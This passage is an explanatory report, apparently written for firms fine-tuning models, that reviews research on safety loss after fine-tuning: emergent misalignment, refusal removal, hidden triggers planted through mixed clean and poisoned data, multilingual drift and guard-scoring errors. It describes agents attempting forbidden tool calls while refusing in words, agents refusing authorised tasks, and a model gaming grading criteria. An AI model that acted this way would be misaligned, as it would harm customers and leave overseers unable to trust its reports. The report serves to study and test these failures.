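In the experiments described so far, every specialist answer was flawed. Real data would mix correct and flawed answers, and Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested such mixtures. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from finance, health, law or programming, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct. The rest were either obviously or subtly wrong, except in programming, where all the errors were obvious. A judge then rated the models' answers to questions outside the specialist subject from 1 (harmless) to 5 (evil). The table shows the share rated 4 or 5.

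| Share of correct training data | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% | 0% |
| 25% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The misbehaviour disappeared in finance and law once half the data were correct, and it never appeared in programming. The paper gives no result for health because it repeats the finance figures where the health figures should be. One model trained on financial answers that were mostly wrong told a user with a pan of burning oil to pour water on it.

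The paper's text does not describe these figures reliably. Its abstract describes a dramatic loss of specialist performance when 10% to 25% of the data are wrong, but no loss of moral alignment. The results section calls both effects insignificant, and the conclusion reports a dramatic drop in both performance and safety at 10%. The tables support the abstract on alignment, but on performance they show a shift from excellent answers to good ones. With 10% obvious errors, 16 of about 100 finance answers were rated excellent, compared with 89 for the original GPT-4o, but almost all the rest were rated good and none dangerous. Even this decline may not be due to the errors. Ouyang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on entirely correct data, so they cannot separate the effect of wrong answers from that of fine-tuning itself.

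Their tables also help show whether a bank's task test would catch the problem. A model trained on data with 75% obviously wrong financial answers would fail, because about half its finance answers were dangerous. The model trained with 75% subtle errors is more worrying, because it gave good or excellent answers to 47 of about 50 finance questions, yet 5% of its answers to unrelated questions were rated evil. A bank might find such a model even harder to spot, because the 500 enquiries it holds back for testing come from the same files as its training data. If the staff replies in those files share a mistake, a model that repeats the mistake will appear accurate.

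Other work also suggests that the flawed share has to be large. According to Betley and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers found that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) needed misaligned models to test a tool for reading a model's internal states. They fine-tuned two open models, with 8 and 9 billion weights, on each of the medical, financial and sports datasets, mixing the flawed advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat. Only one of the six models was clearly misaligned. This was the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 trained on risky financial advice, which gave misaligned answers to 18% of the test prompts, plus or minus 8 percentage points.

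Karvonen and colleagues credit the chat data with suppressing the effect in the other five models. This is plausible, but they report no versions trained without chat, so some of those models might have changed little anyway. The exception also shows that a half-and-half mixture does not always suppress the effect. One possible reason is that the chat contained nothing to contradict the bad financial advice, whereas half of Ouyang and colleagues' data consisted of correct answers in the same subject. If so, a bank would benefit more from adding correct answers about its own products to the training data than from adding general conversation. Neither study shows that a model trained on such a mixture is safe in every setting, since it may still misbehave when triggered, for example by a question that resembles the flawed examples.

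### Removing refusals in one subject

A firm may want to remove some of a model's refusals. A bank's security team needs a model to help with malware in ways that a public chatbot should not, and a hospital's assistant is of little use if it will not discuss drug doses. If the firm could remove refusals in only one subject, those in other subjects would stay in place.

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether this is possible on two open models, Mistral and Qwen, each with about 7 billion weights. They collected a model's own refusals in one subject and trained it to make them less likely. Suppose r is the probability of a refusal under the new model divided by its probability under the original. The training program reduces

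(2/β) log(1 + rᵝ)

where β is a fixed positive number. As r approaches zero, so does this quantity, and the pressure to change the weights fades, which helps to limit damage to the model's other abilities. The method has the attraction that nobody has to write harmful answers for the model to learn from.

The table shows Mistral's refusal rates. "Safety" is a category of harmful requests drawn from public benchmarks. The last column shows the rates after the researchers also trained the model on examples of refusals in the other subjects, along with some harmless requests.

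| Subject of the request | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals removed | "Safety" refusals removed | "Safety" refusals removed, others reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| "Safety" | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 39.6% | 16.7% | 26.0% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% |

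Removing cybersecurity refusals had a fairly contained effect, although the model also refused far fewer "safety" requests. Removing "safety" refusals affected nearly everything, including responses to the bias test's questions, which invite religious prejudice. The model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell only from 59.1% to 58.0%, so an ability test would not have revealed the change.

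The difference between the two columns probably reflects how much each subject overlaps with the others. Before any training, Mushtaq and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the subjects. Cybersecurity overlapped mostly with "safety", which overlapped with all the other subjects. A firm that wants to remove refusals on a subject should therefore define that subject as narrowly as it can.

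Reinforcing the other refusals fully restored those on cybersecurity but only partly restored those on bias. It worked better with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learned from examples of compliant answers. Mistral then refused 96.0% of the bias requests, about as many as at the start, but only 27.7% of the "safety" requests. With the same approach, Qwen's bias refusals recovered to 85%, compared with 100% originally, but its MMLU score fell from 71.7% to 63.0%.

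Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but they counted only refusals and did not test whether the models gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Their results are better understood as safety drift that begins with a deliberate change.

### Objections to the evidence

Much of the criticism of emergent misalignment concerns measurement. The eight questions behind the 20% figure for GPT-4o were chosen after the fact because they produced striking answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Since the original model never recommended murder to someone who asked about a marriage, a few clear cases of the fine-tuned model doing so are enough to show that the effect exists, but not to estimate how often a bank's customers would encounter it. Betley and colleagues accept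 that their tests may not predict harm in practice. Later studies that used more questions still found the effect, including one by Li and colleagues that used 822 questions from real users.

A judge may also count some answers as misaligned when they don't show that a narrow flaw has become a general one. A model trained on fiction might answer a serious question with a lurid story, and a small model might say that an electrical socket is safe to touch because it lacks basic knowledge of electricity. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had received no safety training, it put destructive computer commands into otherwise harmless lists. The judge counted these answers as misaligned, although the model was only repeating its training. The researchers then applied a much stricter test of coherence and checked the remaining answers by hand. Judges are imperfect even in clearer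 cases. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand and found a correlation of only 0.60 between their scores and their judge's. For a company, the distinction between emergent misalignment and ignorance matters mainly for finding the cause, since a customer who touches the socket can be hurt either way.

The strongest objection is that the effect often fails to appear. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained each open model twice with different random seeds and compared it with a version trained on secure code, to exclude general degradation from fine-tuning. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about being betrayed by someone trusted. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both runs. Those two were among the largest, with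 235 billion and 671 billion weights.

Despite this evidence, a bank or hospital with an 8-billion-weight model could still be at risk, because the effect can depend on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them did worse on the same test. Some of this decline is to be expected, because the test includes questions about human safety, which is close to what the training data taught. That explanation applies less to a separate benchmark of truthfulness, on which seven of the 12 models also did worse. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an experiment by Chua and colleagues in which a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data.

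Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the effect is avoidable because it comes from training for too long. In the insecure-code experiment, the open models had learned 93% of the task, on average, before misalignment appeared, so developers could save several versions during training and keep an early one. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would help, because their model kept improving at the task after its misalignment began to grow. With the medical data, however, misalignment appeared after about 39% of training, and no model could learn at least 90% of the task without it. It is also unclear what early stopping would achieve for a bank, because the task in these experiments was to produce flawed answers, whereas a bank wants its model to learn the good replies in a mixed dataset and ignore the bad ones.

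A quick fix for misalignment may be less reliable than it seems. Betley and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that a small amount of further training on good examples greatly reduces misalignment. Rao and colleagues at first found that as few as 40 examples of safe financial advice realigned their misaligned model, which then stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. A bank that repairs a model with a batch of good replies should therefore repeat its tests after any later training.

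### Flawed data in a reviewed collection

Most of the datasets in these experiments were written at least partly by other language models, which makes the errors unusually consistent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came closest to using real professional data. They fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The effect of the upvoted answers suggests that correctness isn't the only factor, though forum posts differ from a bank's letters in tone as well as accuracy. The OpenAI researchers also found broad misalignment after training on incorrect answers written by people, but it was strongly associated with incoherent replies, which a bank would be more likely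 to notice.

None of these studies measured how many errors survive review in the records of a bank, hospital or law firm. If the thresholds found for GPT-4o carried over to the invented bank's model, more than 2,500 of its 5,000 replies would have to be wrong to cause emergent misalignment. Occasional slips by staff could not produce that many, particularly after a review. For ordinary reviewed data, emergent misalignment therefore looks much less likely than the loss of refusals, which can happen without any flawed examples.

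Errors with a common cause are a greater concern. A law firm might train on thousands of memos that rely on a repealed statute, or a bank might add model-generated replies that repeat the same error about its fees. Reviewers who share the mistaken belief would approve them all. These errors are unintentional, and the experiment in which users asked for vulnerable code suggests that a model may learn less harmful behaviour from content with no apparent intent to harm, although that experiment did not involve mistakes.

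The intent would look worse in replies that steer customers towards expensive products, discourage complaints or play down investment risks. Such replies could make up most of a sales team's correspondence, and a reviewer who checked only the facts might find nothing to correct. The risky financial advice in the experiments was much cruder, so it is unknown whether a model trained on these subtler replies would learn a general disregard for the customer.

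## Situations that the usual tests do not cover

The invented bank plans to test its model on 500 held-out enquiries, and would probably also run a public safety benchmark. Premise 3 of the case for release is that such tests cover the situations where a change in behaviour would show. But the enquiries cover only the behaviour that training was meant to improve. The benchmark covers more, but it typically consists of single questions in English to a chatbot from someone with an obviously bad purpose, unlike most of the bank's customers.

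### What a task test measures

The accuracy score estimates how well the model answers, on average, enquiries like those in the bank's files. Two models that answer these enquiries equally well get the same score, even if one of them would also help to forge a payslip, because the enquiries include no such request. Marking 50,000 enquiries instead of 500 would make the estimate more precise, but it still would not measure whether the model helps with forgery.

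A model's task score can rise while its safety falls. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, on harmless demonstrations of web browsing. After training, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 completed 22.4% of ordinary web tasks, up from 2.4%. It also carried out 61.9% of a separate set of harmful tasks, up from 23.8%, and refused 7.9%, down from 31.7%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 63 harmful tasks, in which case refusals fell from 20 to five.

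Some of the extra harm comes from greater competence, since an agent that can barely use a browser will also fail at harmful tasks. After training, a Qwen model carried out far more harmful tasks (57.1%, up from 14.3%) even though it also refused more often. Greater competence does not explain why Llama refused less often. In the coding version of the experiment, the share of harmful tasks Llama carried out rose from 43.4% to 66.1% after training. Its success rate on ordinary tasks was 71.8% both before and after, so a test of ordinary tasks alone would have shown no effect from the training.

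### Subjects that general benchmarks leave out

General safety benchmarks mostly cover weapons, crime and abuse. A greater risk for a bank is a model that recommends a volatile fund to a pensioner, for a hospital one that suggests an unsafe dose, and for a law firm one that invents a precedent. In these cases the question is legitimate and the harm comes from a wrong answer, so a test that counts refusals would miss the error even if it included the question.

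A general benchmark can also miss specialist failures that involve refusals. For example, Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant stopped refusing requests on fair-lending grounds.

Safety tests exist for specialist subjects, particularly medicine, but many have other gaps. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) compares eight earlier safety benchmarks. The three medical ones consist of single questions, and the only one with longer conversations is a general benchmark in English.

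### Longer conversations

Liu and colleagues built a Japanese medical test of 2,345 three-turn conversations that work up to a harmful request. Language models wrote questions that would breach one of 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association, on matters such as informed consent and end-of-life care. The researchers kept the 1,935 questions that at least two of five other models refused. Models then turned each question into conversations using seven strategies, such as presenting the request as fiction or historical research. Two judge models mark every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the score is the average of their marks.

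Across 22 models, the median score was about 9.5 for the first answer, 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed above 9 throughout, so scores do not always decline over a conversation. Two models fine-tuned for medicine scored lower than the models they were built from. II-Medical-8B averaged 4.50, compared with 5.60 for Qwen3-8B, and II-Medical-32B scored 4.85, compared with 6.40 for its starting model.

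Length alone may not explain the decline. The example Liu and colleagues give opens with an innocent academic question that any model can answer safely, and the requests grow more harmful with each turn. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would have had to give each model the last request without the earlier turns and compare the scores. The distinction hardly matters to a bank, because a test that stops after one message never reaches the point where these models failed.

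The marks are also better for comparing models than for judging single answers. The two judges' marks correlated at 0.64 on individual answers and 0.975 on the models' averages.

### Other languages

A bank may train a model on enquiries in one language and test it in another, usually because the best-known benchmarks are in English. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, measured the safety effects that this mismatch can hide. They wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned six small models (0.6 to 4 billion weights) on each version. They then tested the models on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, both in English and in the language of training. With repeats and variations, the study covers 357 models.

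The table shows the share of harmful requests that the three smallest models answered, before and after one pass through the training data.

| Starting model | Language of training | Tested in English | Tested in the language of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
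| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Training in Hindi made the Llama model answer more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi. Qwen3 seems to have become safer, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training simply damaged it.

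A bank that tests only in English should worry most about the result for the larger Gemma 3 model, which has 4 billion weights. When the researchers trained and tested it in English, almost nothing changed. After training in Portuguese, it answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. But training in other languages generally reduced the number it answered in English, so an English test could easily have shown an improvement.

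The fourfold increase is the most extreme result, and large multiples are easier to reach in other languages because models usually started from a lower rate there than in English. The training settings were also fairly aggressive. With gentler settings, the Portuguese-trained Gemma in the table answered 42.5% of the Portuguese requests instead of 60.3%, still more than double its starting rate. Scores on a short version of MMLU did not reliably rise or fall with safety, so an ability test could not replace safety tests in the missing languages.

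Models sometimes do worse on safety tests in English than in other languages. Liu and colleagues tested six medical models on equivalent material in English and Japanese, and all six were less safe in English. The share of conversations in which every answer scored above 2 was between 14% and 36% in Japanese, and between 8% and 16% in English. A bank therefore can't rely on one language as the cautious choice for testing and skip the others.

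### Questions that resemble the training data

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce a model that is misaligned only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a specific word. A tester who does not know the word has little chance of finding the problem. In other models, the trigger may be a format or a situation.

The training data can also create an unplanned trigger. When Betley and colleagues asked their questions in a format that called for answers laid out as code, every model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often, including models that had seemed unaffected when asked the same questions without that format.

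In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual open questions, and it scored the same as the original model on a truthfulness benchmark. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

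In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. They then added an instruction to fill in a template formatted as code. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, this instruction produced misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

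These results give a bank less reason to be reassured by experiments in which emergent misalignment vanished once half the data were correct. Those experiments used questions that did not resemble the training data. If the bank's flawed replies all concern one product, they might cause no visible harm elsewhere but still affect answers whenever a customer mentions that product. This could happen even if far fewer than half the replies were flawed. Dubiński and colleagues found some effect with 5% insecure code, which would correspond to 250 of the bank's 5,000 replies. However, insecure code and poisonous recipes are very different from a clerk's mistakes, and nobody has shown that ordinary errors have the same effect.

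Dubiński and colleagues revisited the experiment in which users asked for vulnerable code to use in teaching. They confirmed that GPT-4.1 seemed aligned on the standard questions after this training, but when they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Retraining on good examples reduces the problem but may not eliminate it. After GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code, the researchers trained it on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat examples. It then looked aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding instruction, while the original model gave none.

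### Clean data that makes a trigger work

An organisation might check a doubtful batch of examples by training a trial model on that batch alone. If the trial model behaves well, the batch looks safe to add to the rest. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a batch can pass this check and still be unsafe to add.

In their clearest demonstration, the researchers told a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these examples, never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for users with other names or none. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael,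 and never otherwise.

In the first set of examples, the name and the number task always occur together, so training could link German to either. Linking it to the task requires a smaller change to the model, and the link then never shows in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only good predictor. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The strength of the hidden behaviour, as a fraction of its full strength, is

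L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples (those with the unwanted trait), n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. If the added examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03.

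The effect also occurred with misalignment, but it was weaker. In the poisoned examples, an instruction told the assistant to game the criteria used to grade its work, and the assistant did so. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training. When 80% of the training examples were clean answers to similar tasks under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. The model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers to only 4.5% of questions under the normal instruction, so a tester who used only that instruction would have seen nothing unusual.

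For a bank, the nearest equivalent would be a batch of replies from one supplier, all with the same sign-off, mixed into thousands of similar replies from its own staff. The sign-off could become the trigger. Clarke and colleagues also warn about models trained on the outputs of several specialist models. If one specialist has an unwanted trait, the new model might show it only in that specialist's subject, and a test that left out the subject would miss it. So far the evidence on language models comes from two small ones, trained on data the researchers designed for the purpose.

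### Agents that refuse in words and act anyway

Banks increasingly connect models to software tools, for example to look up accounts or make payments. Most safety benchmarks assess only the text a model writes. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models with simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance, pharmaceuticals and law. They looked for cases where a model refused a request in its final message but had already attempted the forbidden tool call.

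Separate scores for what a model says and what it does cannot show whether it refuses a request and carries it out anyway. If a model refuses half the requests and carries out half, those could be different requests or the same ones. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore counted the cases where both happened, and found them in all six models. Even when instructed to check that each action was authorised, the models did this 219 times in at most 4,536 runs. The final message in these cases contained none of the planted personal data, so some would amount to an agent opening a file and then declining to reveal its contents, which a bank would still have to treat as unauthorised access.

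Rewording the standing instructions changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks, but the models attempted the calls just as often.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two models followed every rule when they could only write text. Once they had tools, they had violation rates of up to 85% under the same prompts and rules.

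Neither study involved fine-tuning, so they show that chat tests are a poor guide to how agents in general behave, but not that specialist training widens the gap. Hahm and colleagues provide evidence that it does, since their agents became more likely to carry out harmful tasks after harmless training.

An agent can also fail by refusing tasks it is authorised to do. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), a test of 4,000 tasks, GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. A bank that tested only whether an agent blocks unauthorised actions would approve one that might refuse to close a dead customer's account for the executor.

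### What providers check

Companies that sell fine-tuning run some safety tests on their customers' models. OpenAI assesses each fine-tuned model in 13 categories and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail, according to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. The categories include hate, self-harm, violence, sexual content, instructions for illicit acts and the handling of sensitive data. Another covers advice that breaches OpenAI's policies, which might catch some bad financial or medical guidance. In the same guide, OpenAI still tells customers to run their own evaluations for their particular use.

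Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a narrower check for GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-4o. Microsoft screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. It then simulates conversations with the fine-tuned model and looks for the same four kinds of content. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and the service records only whether the model is deployable. A bank whose model passed would not learn by what margin, or whether the model was less safe than before fine-tuning.

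A model with any of the gaps described above could pass such checks. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on poisonous recipes through OpenAI's service and could use the model afterwards, so it must have passed the checks if they applied to it.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, so fewer organisations will have even this protection from OpenAI. Since July 2, 2026, it has also refused new training jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. Microsoft still sells fine-tuning, including for open models such as Llama 3.3. An organisation that downloads an open model and trains it on its own computers, as the invented bank does, gets no check from a provider.

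### Which gaps are cheap to close

Premise 3 requires the tests to cover situations that customers will bring about and in which fine-tuning is known to change behaviour. Some of these take very little work to add. The bank could correctly reply that no set of tests covers everything, and that anyone who demanded complete coverage would never release a model, but premise 3 does not require complete coverage.

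Language is perhaps the easiest gap to cover. Hawkins and colleagues have published SORRY-Bench in eight languages besides English, with corrections by native speakers, so a bank that serves customers in Spanish or Hindi can run the same test in those languages. Imitating the training data also takes little work. The bank can put the harmful requests it already uses into the layout of its own training examples, with the same greeting, the same standing instruction and the name of a product. Dubiński and colleagues raised a rate from below 0.4% to 22.3% with only a few lines of template.

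For longer conversations, the bank could place each harmful request after several ordinary messages from its records. This would show whether the model still refuses after a normal chat, although it would not reproduce the gradual persuasion in JMedEthicBench. Testing an agent takes more work, because someone has to build simulated tools and list the actions each user may request. A program can then check the log of tool calls without a judge model. Tests in specialist subjects cost the most, because experts have to write the questions and decide which answers are acceptable.

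The bank cannot write a test for a trigger it does not know about, and random sampling is unlikely to find one. If one customer message in 10,000 contained the trigger, a test on 500 real messages would have about a 5% chance of including it, while customers sending 20,000 messages a day would set it off about twice a day. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing marks of origin, such as a supplier's templates, before mixing data from several sources, but have not tested this.

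## Errors in scoring and the limits of small samples

Even if the invented bank's tests cover the situations where a change in behaviour would show, the bank still has to decide which answers count as failures and infer from a few hundred answers how the model will treat everyone else. Premise 4 is that the scores are accurate and the samples are large enough. A guard or judge model usually does the scoring, and its mistakes can make a harmless model look dangerous or hide a dangerous one.

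### Guards that misread short answers

Some specialist models give very short answers. A bank might train one to sort enquiries into categories, or a hospital might train one to choose billing codes. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary safety tests can give badly wrong results for such models. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets. One was ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren in which the correct answer is a single letter. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, to label the answers.

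After training on ARC, the share of answers that the guard labelled harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, and from 6.8% to 35.8% for one with 8 billion. The researchers read a sample of the smaller model's answers and found that most were incoherent and only one character long. A reply such as "C" doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful request, but the guard labelled many such replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the guard misclassified a loss of ability as a loss of safety, probably because its training contained nothing like these exchanges.

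Training on true-or-false questions had the opposite effect on the smaller Qwen model, cutting the share of its replies rated harmful from 27.0% to 5.2%. The drop may only mean that the guard is less likely to rate "False" as harmful than "C". A Llama model trained on the same questions replied "FALSE" when a user asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder. Counting refusals would not help much, since neither "False" nor "C" is a refusal.

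Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether the answers make sense before trusting a safety score. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

T is the number of tokens in the answer. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely tokens. High values suggest incoherent text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the specialist task, because a model that can only choose between options might still choose a harmful one.

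Longer answers can still produce conflicting scores. When the researchers trained the models on general instructions, a second scoring model, which measures compliance instead of harm, usually gave higher rates than the guard. For the smallest Llama model, the share of answers the guard marked harmful fell between the first and fifth passes through the data, while the compliance rate generally rose. After training on school mathematics, the 8-billion-weight Llama looked safer than its starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly malicious requests, although the same guard scored both. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers in the insecure-code experiment also depended heavily on the choice of questions.

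### A real rise that a guard exaggerated

*Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) used a guard model to flag answers to harmful requests, and people checked its verdicts. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, and repeated the training with three random seeds. They gave the model 291 harmful requests in each language before and after training. The guard flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers before training and 17.9% after it, with no detectable change in English.

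Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the training runs without knowing which model had written them. All three found that harmful answers had become more common, by 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points. The guard's figure for that run was 14.1 points, so the readers confirmed about 40% to 75% of the rise.

Nikkumbh and colleagues also ran the same guard on answers to harmless questions that sound alarming, and the share it flagged in Korean rose from 5.6% to 11.1% after fine-tuning. The guard may therefore have reacted partly to the style of the fine-tuned model's answers. If style explained this whole increase, subtracting it from the increase on harmful requests would leave a rise of 7.2 points. This is only a rough estimate, because a model that refuses less also answers more of these alarming-sounding questions, and nobody read those answers.

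Human readers can disagree as well. On a second model, IBM's Granite, the share of answers the guard flagged in Korean rose from 19.2% to 40.3% after training. One reader, a member of the research team, marked 83 of 150 answers unsafe before training and 84 after. An outside reader also found no clear rise, but two others did. If a bank asks one employee to check its guard's disputed results, the employee's judgments may reflect little more than their own idea of harm.

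### How scoring errors change a measured rate

Let r be the true share of harmful answers. The scorer flags a share s of the harmful answers and, by mistake, a share e of the harmless ones. The share it flags overall is then

f = s·r + e·(1 − r)

which can be solved for the true share:

r = (f − e) / (s − e)

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned small models on subtly bad medical advice and used another language model to classify their answers to new medical questions. When he tested this classifier on answers he already knew to be good or bad, it passed all the good ones but flagged only 77% of the bad ones. The classifier flagged 54% of one fine-tuned model's answers. If it was equally accurate on those answers, the true share of bad answers was 0.54/0.77, or about 70%. A hospital that relied on the flagged share would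 underestimate the harm.

When harm is rare, false flags matter more. Suppose 1% of the bank's answers are harmful, and its guard catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag about 2.9% of answers, and more than two-thirds of the flags will be wrong.

A before-and-after comparison removes some of this error. If s and e are the same for both models, the change in the flagged share is

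f₂ − f₁ = (s − e)(r₂ − r₁)

So the comparison understates a real change but does not create a false one or reverse the direction of change, as long as the scorer flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones. Kaplan relies on this when he argues that an imperfect judge can still detect drift if its biases stay the same.

The guard's error rates may change after fine-tuning. In one of the readings by a member of Nikkumbh and colleagues' team, the guard flagged 3 of the 148 pre-training answers that the reader considered safe, and 9 of 135 after training, so e, the share of safe answers flagged, rose from 2% to nearly 7%. If the bank's guard changed in this way while the true rate of harm stayed at 1%, the flagged share would rise from 2.9% to about 7.5%. In 500 answers, the number of flags would rise from about 14 to 37 or 38, with no increase in harmful answers.

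The bank can estimate s and e by having people label a small random sample of answers. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) combines such a sample with a much larger set of judge labels to test whether a model's failure rate exceeds a chosen limit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same kind of data to estimate the failure rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is below 0.2. The labelled sample should include answers from both the starting model and the fine-tuned one, since a guard's error rates may differ between them.

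A bank might respond to a false alarm by abandoning a useful model or applying a repair that makes the model refuse legitimate requests. Nikkumbh and colleagues found such refusals with the more effective of the repairs they compared. A missed failure is usually worse, but a bank that makes its guard more sensitive to avoid misses will have more false alarms to investigate.

### Differences between runs and settings

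Even with a perfect scorer, an evaluation would give different results from run to run, because a model usually chooses each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable token.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety results vary between fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two general datasets, using five random seeds for each combination. They saved each model after every pass through the data and tested it on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, two Llama models trained on the same data for the same time, differing only in their seed, answered 73% and 82% of the requests, a gap of about 40 answers.

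Repeated tests of a single model also gave different results, and the fine-tuned models generally varied more than the starting models. When asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama scolded the user on one attempt and wrote racist abuse on another. The Llama models answered more harmful requests at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while temperature made no visible difference to the Mistral models. A bank that tests a model at zero but serves customers at 0.7 could underestimate how often it answers harmful requests.

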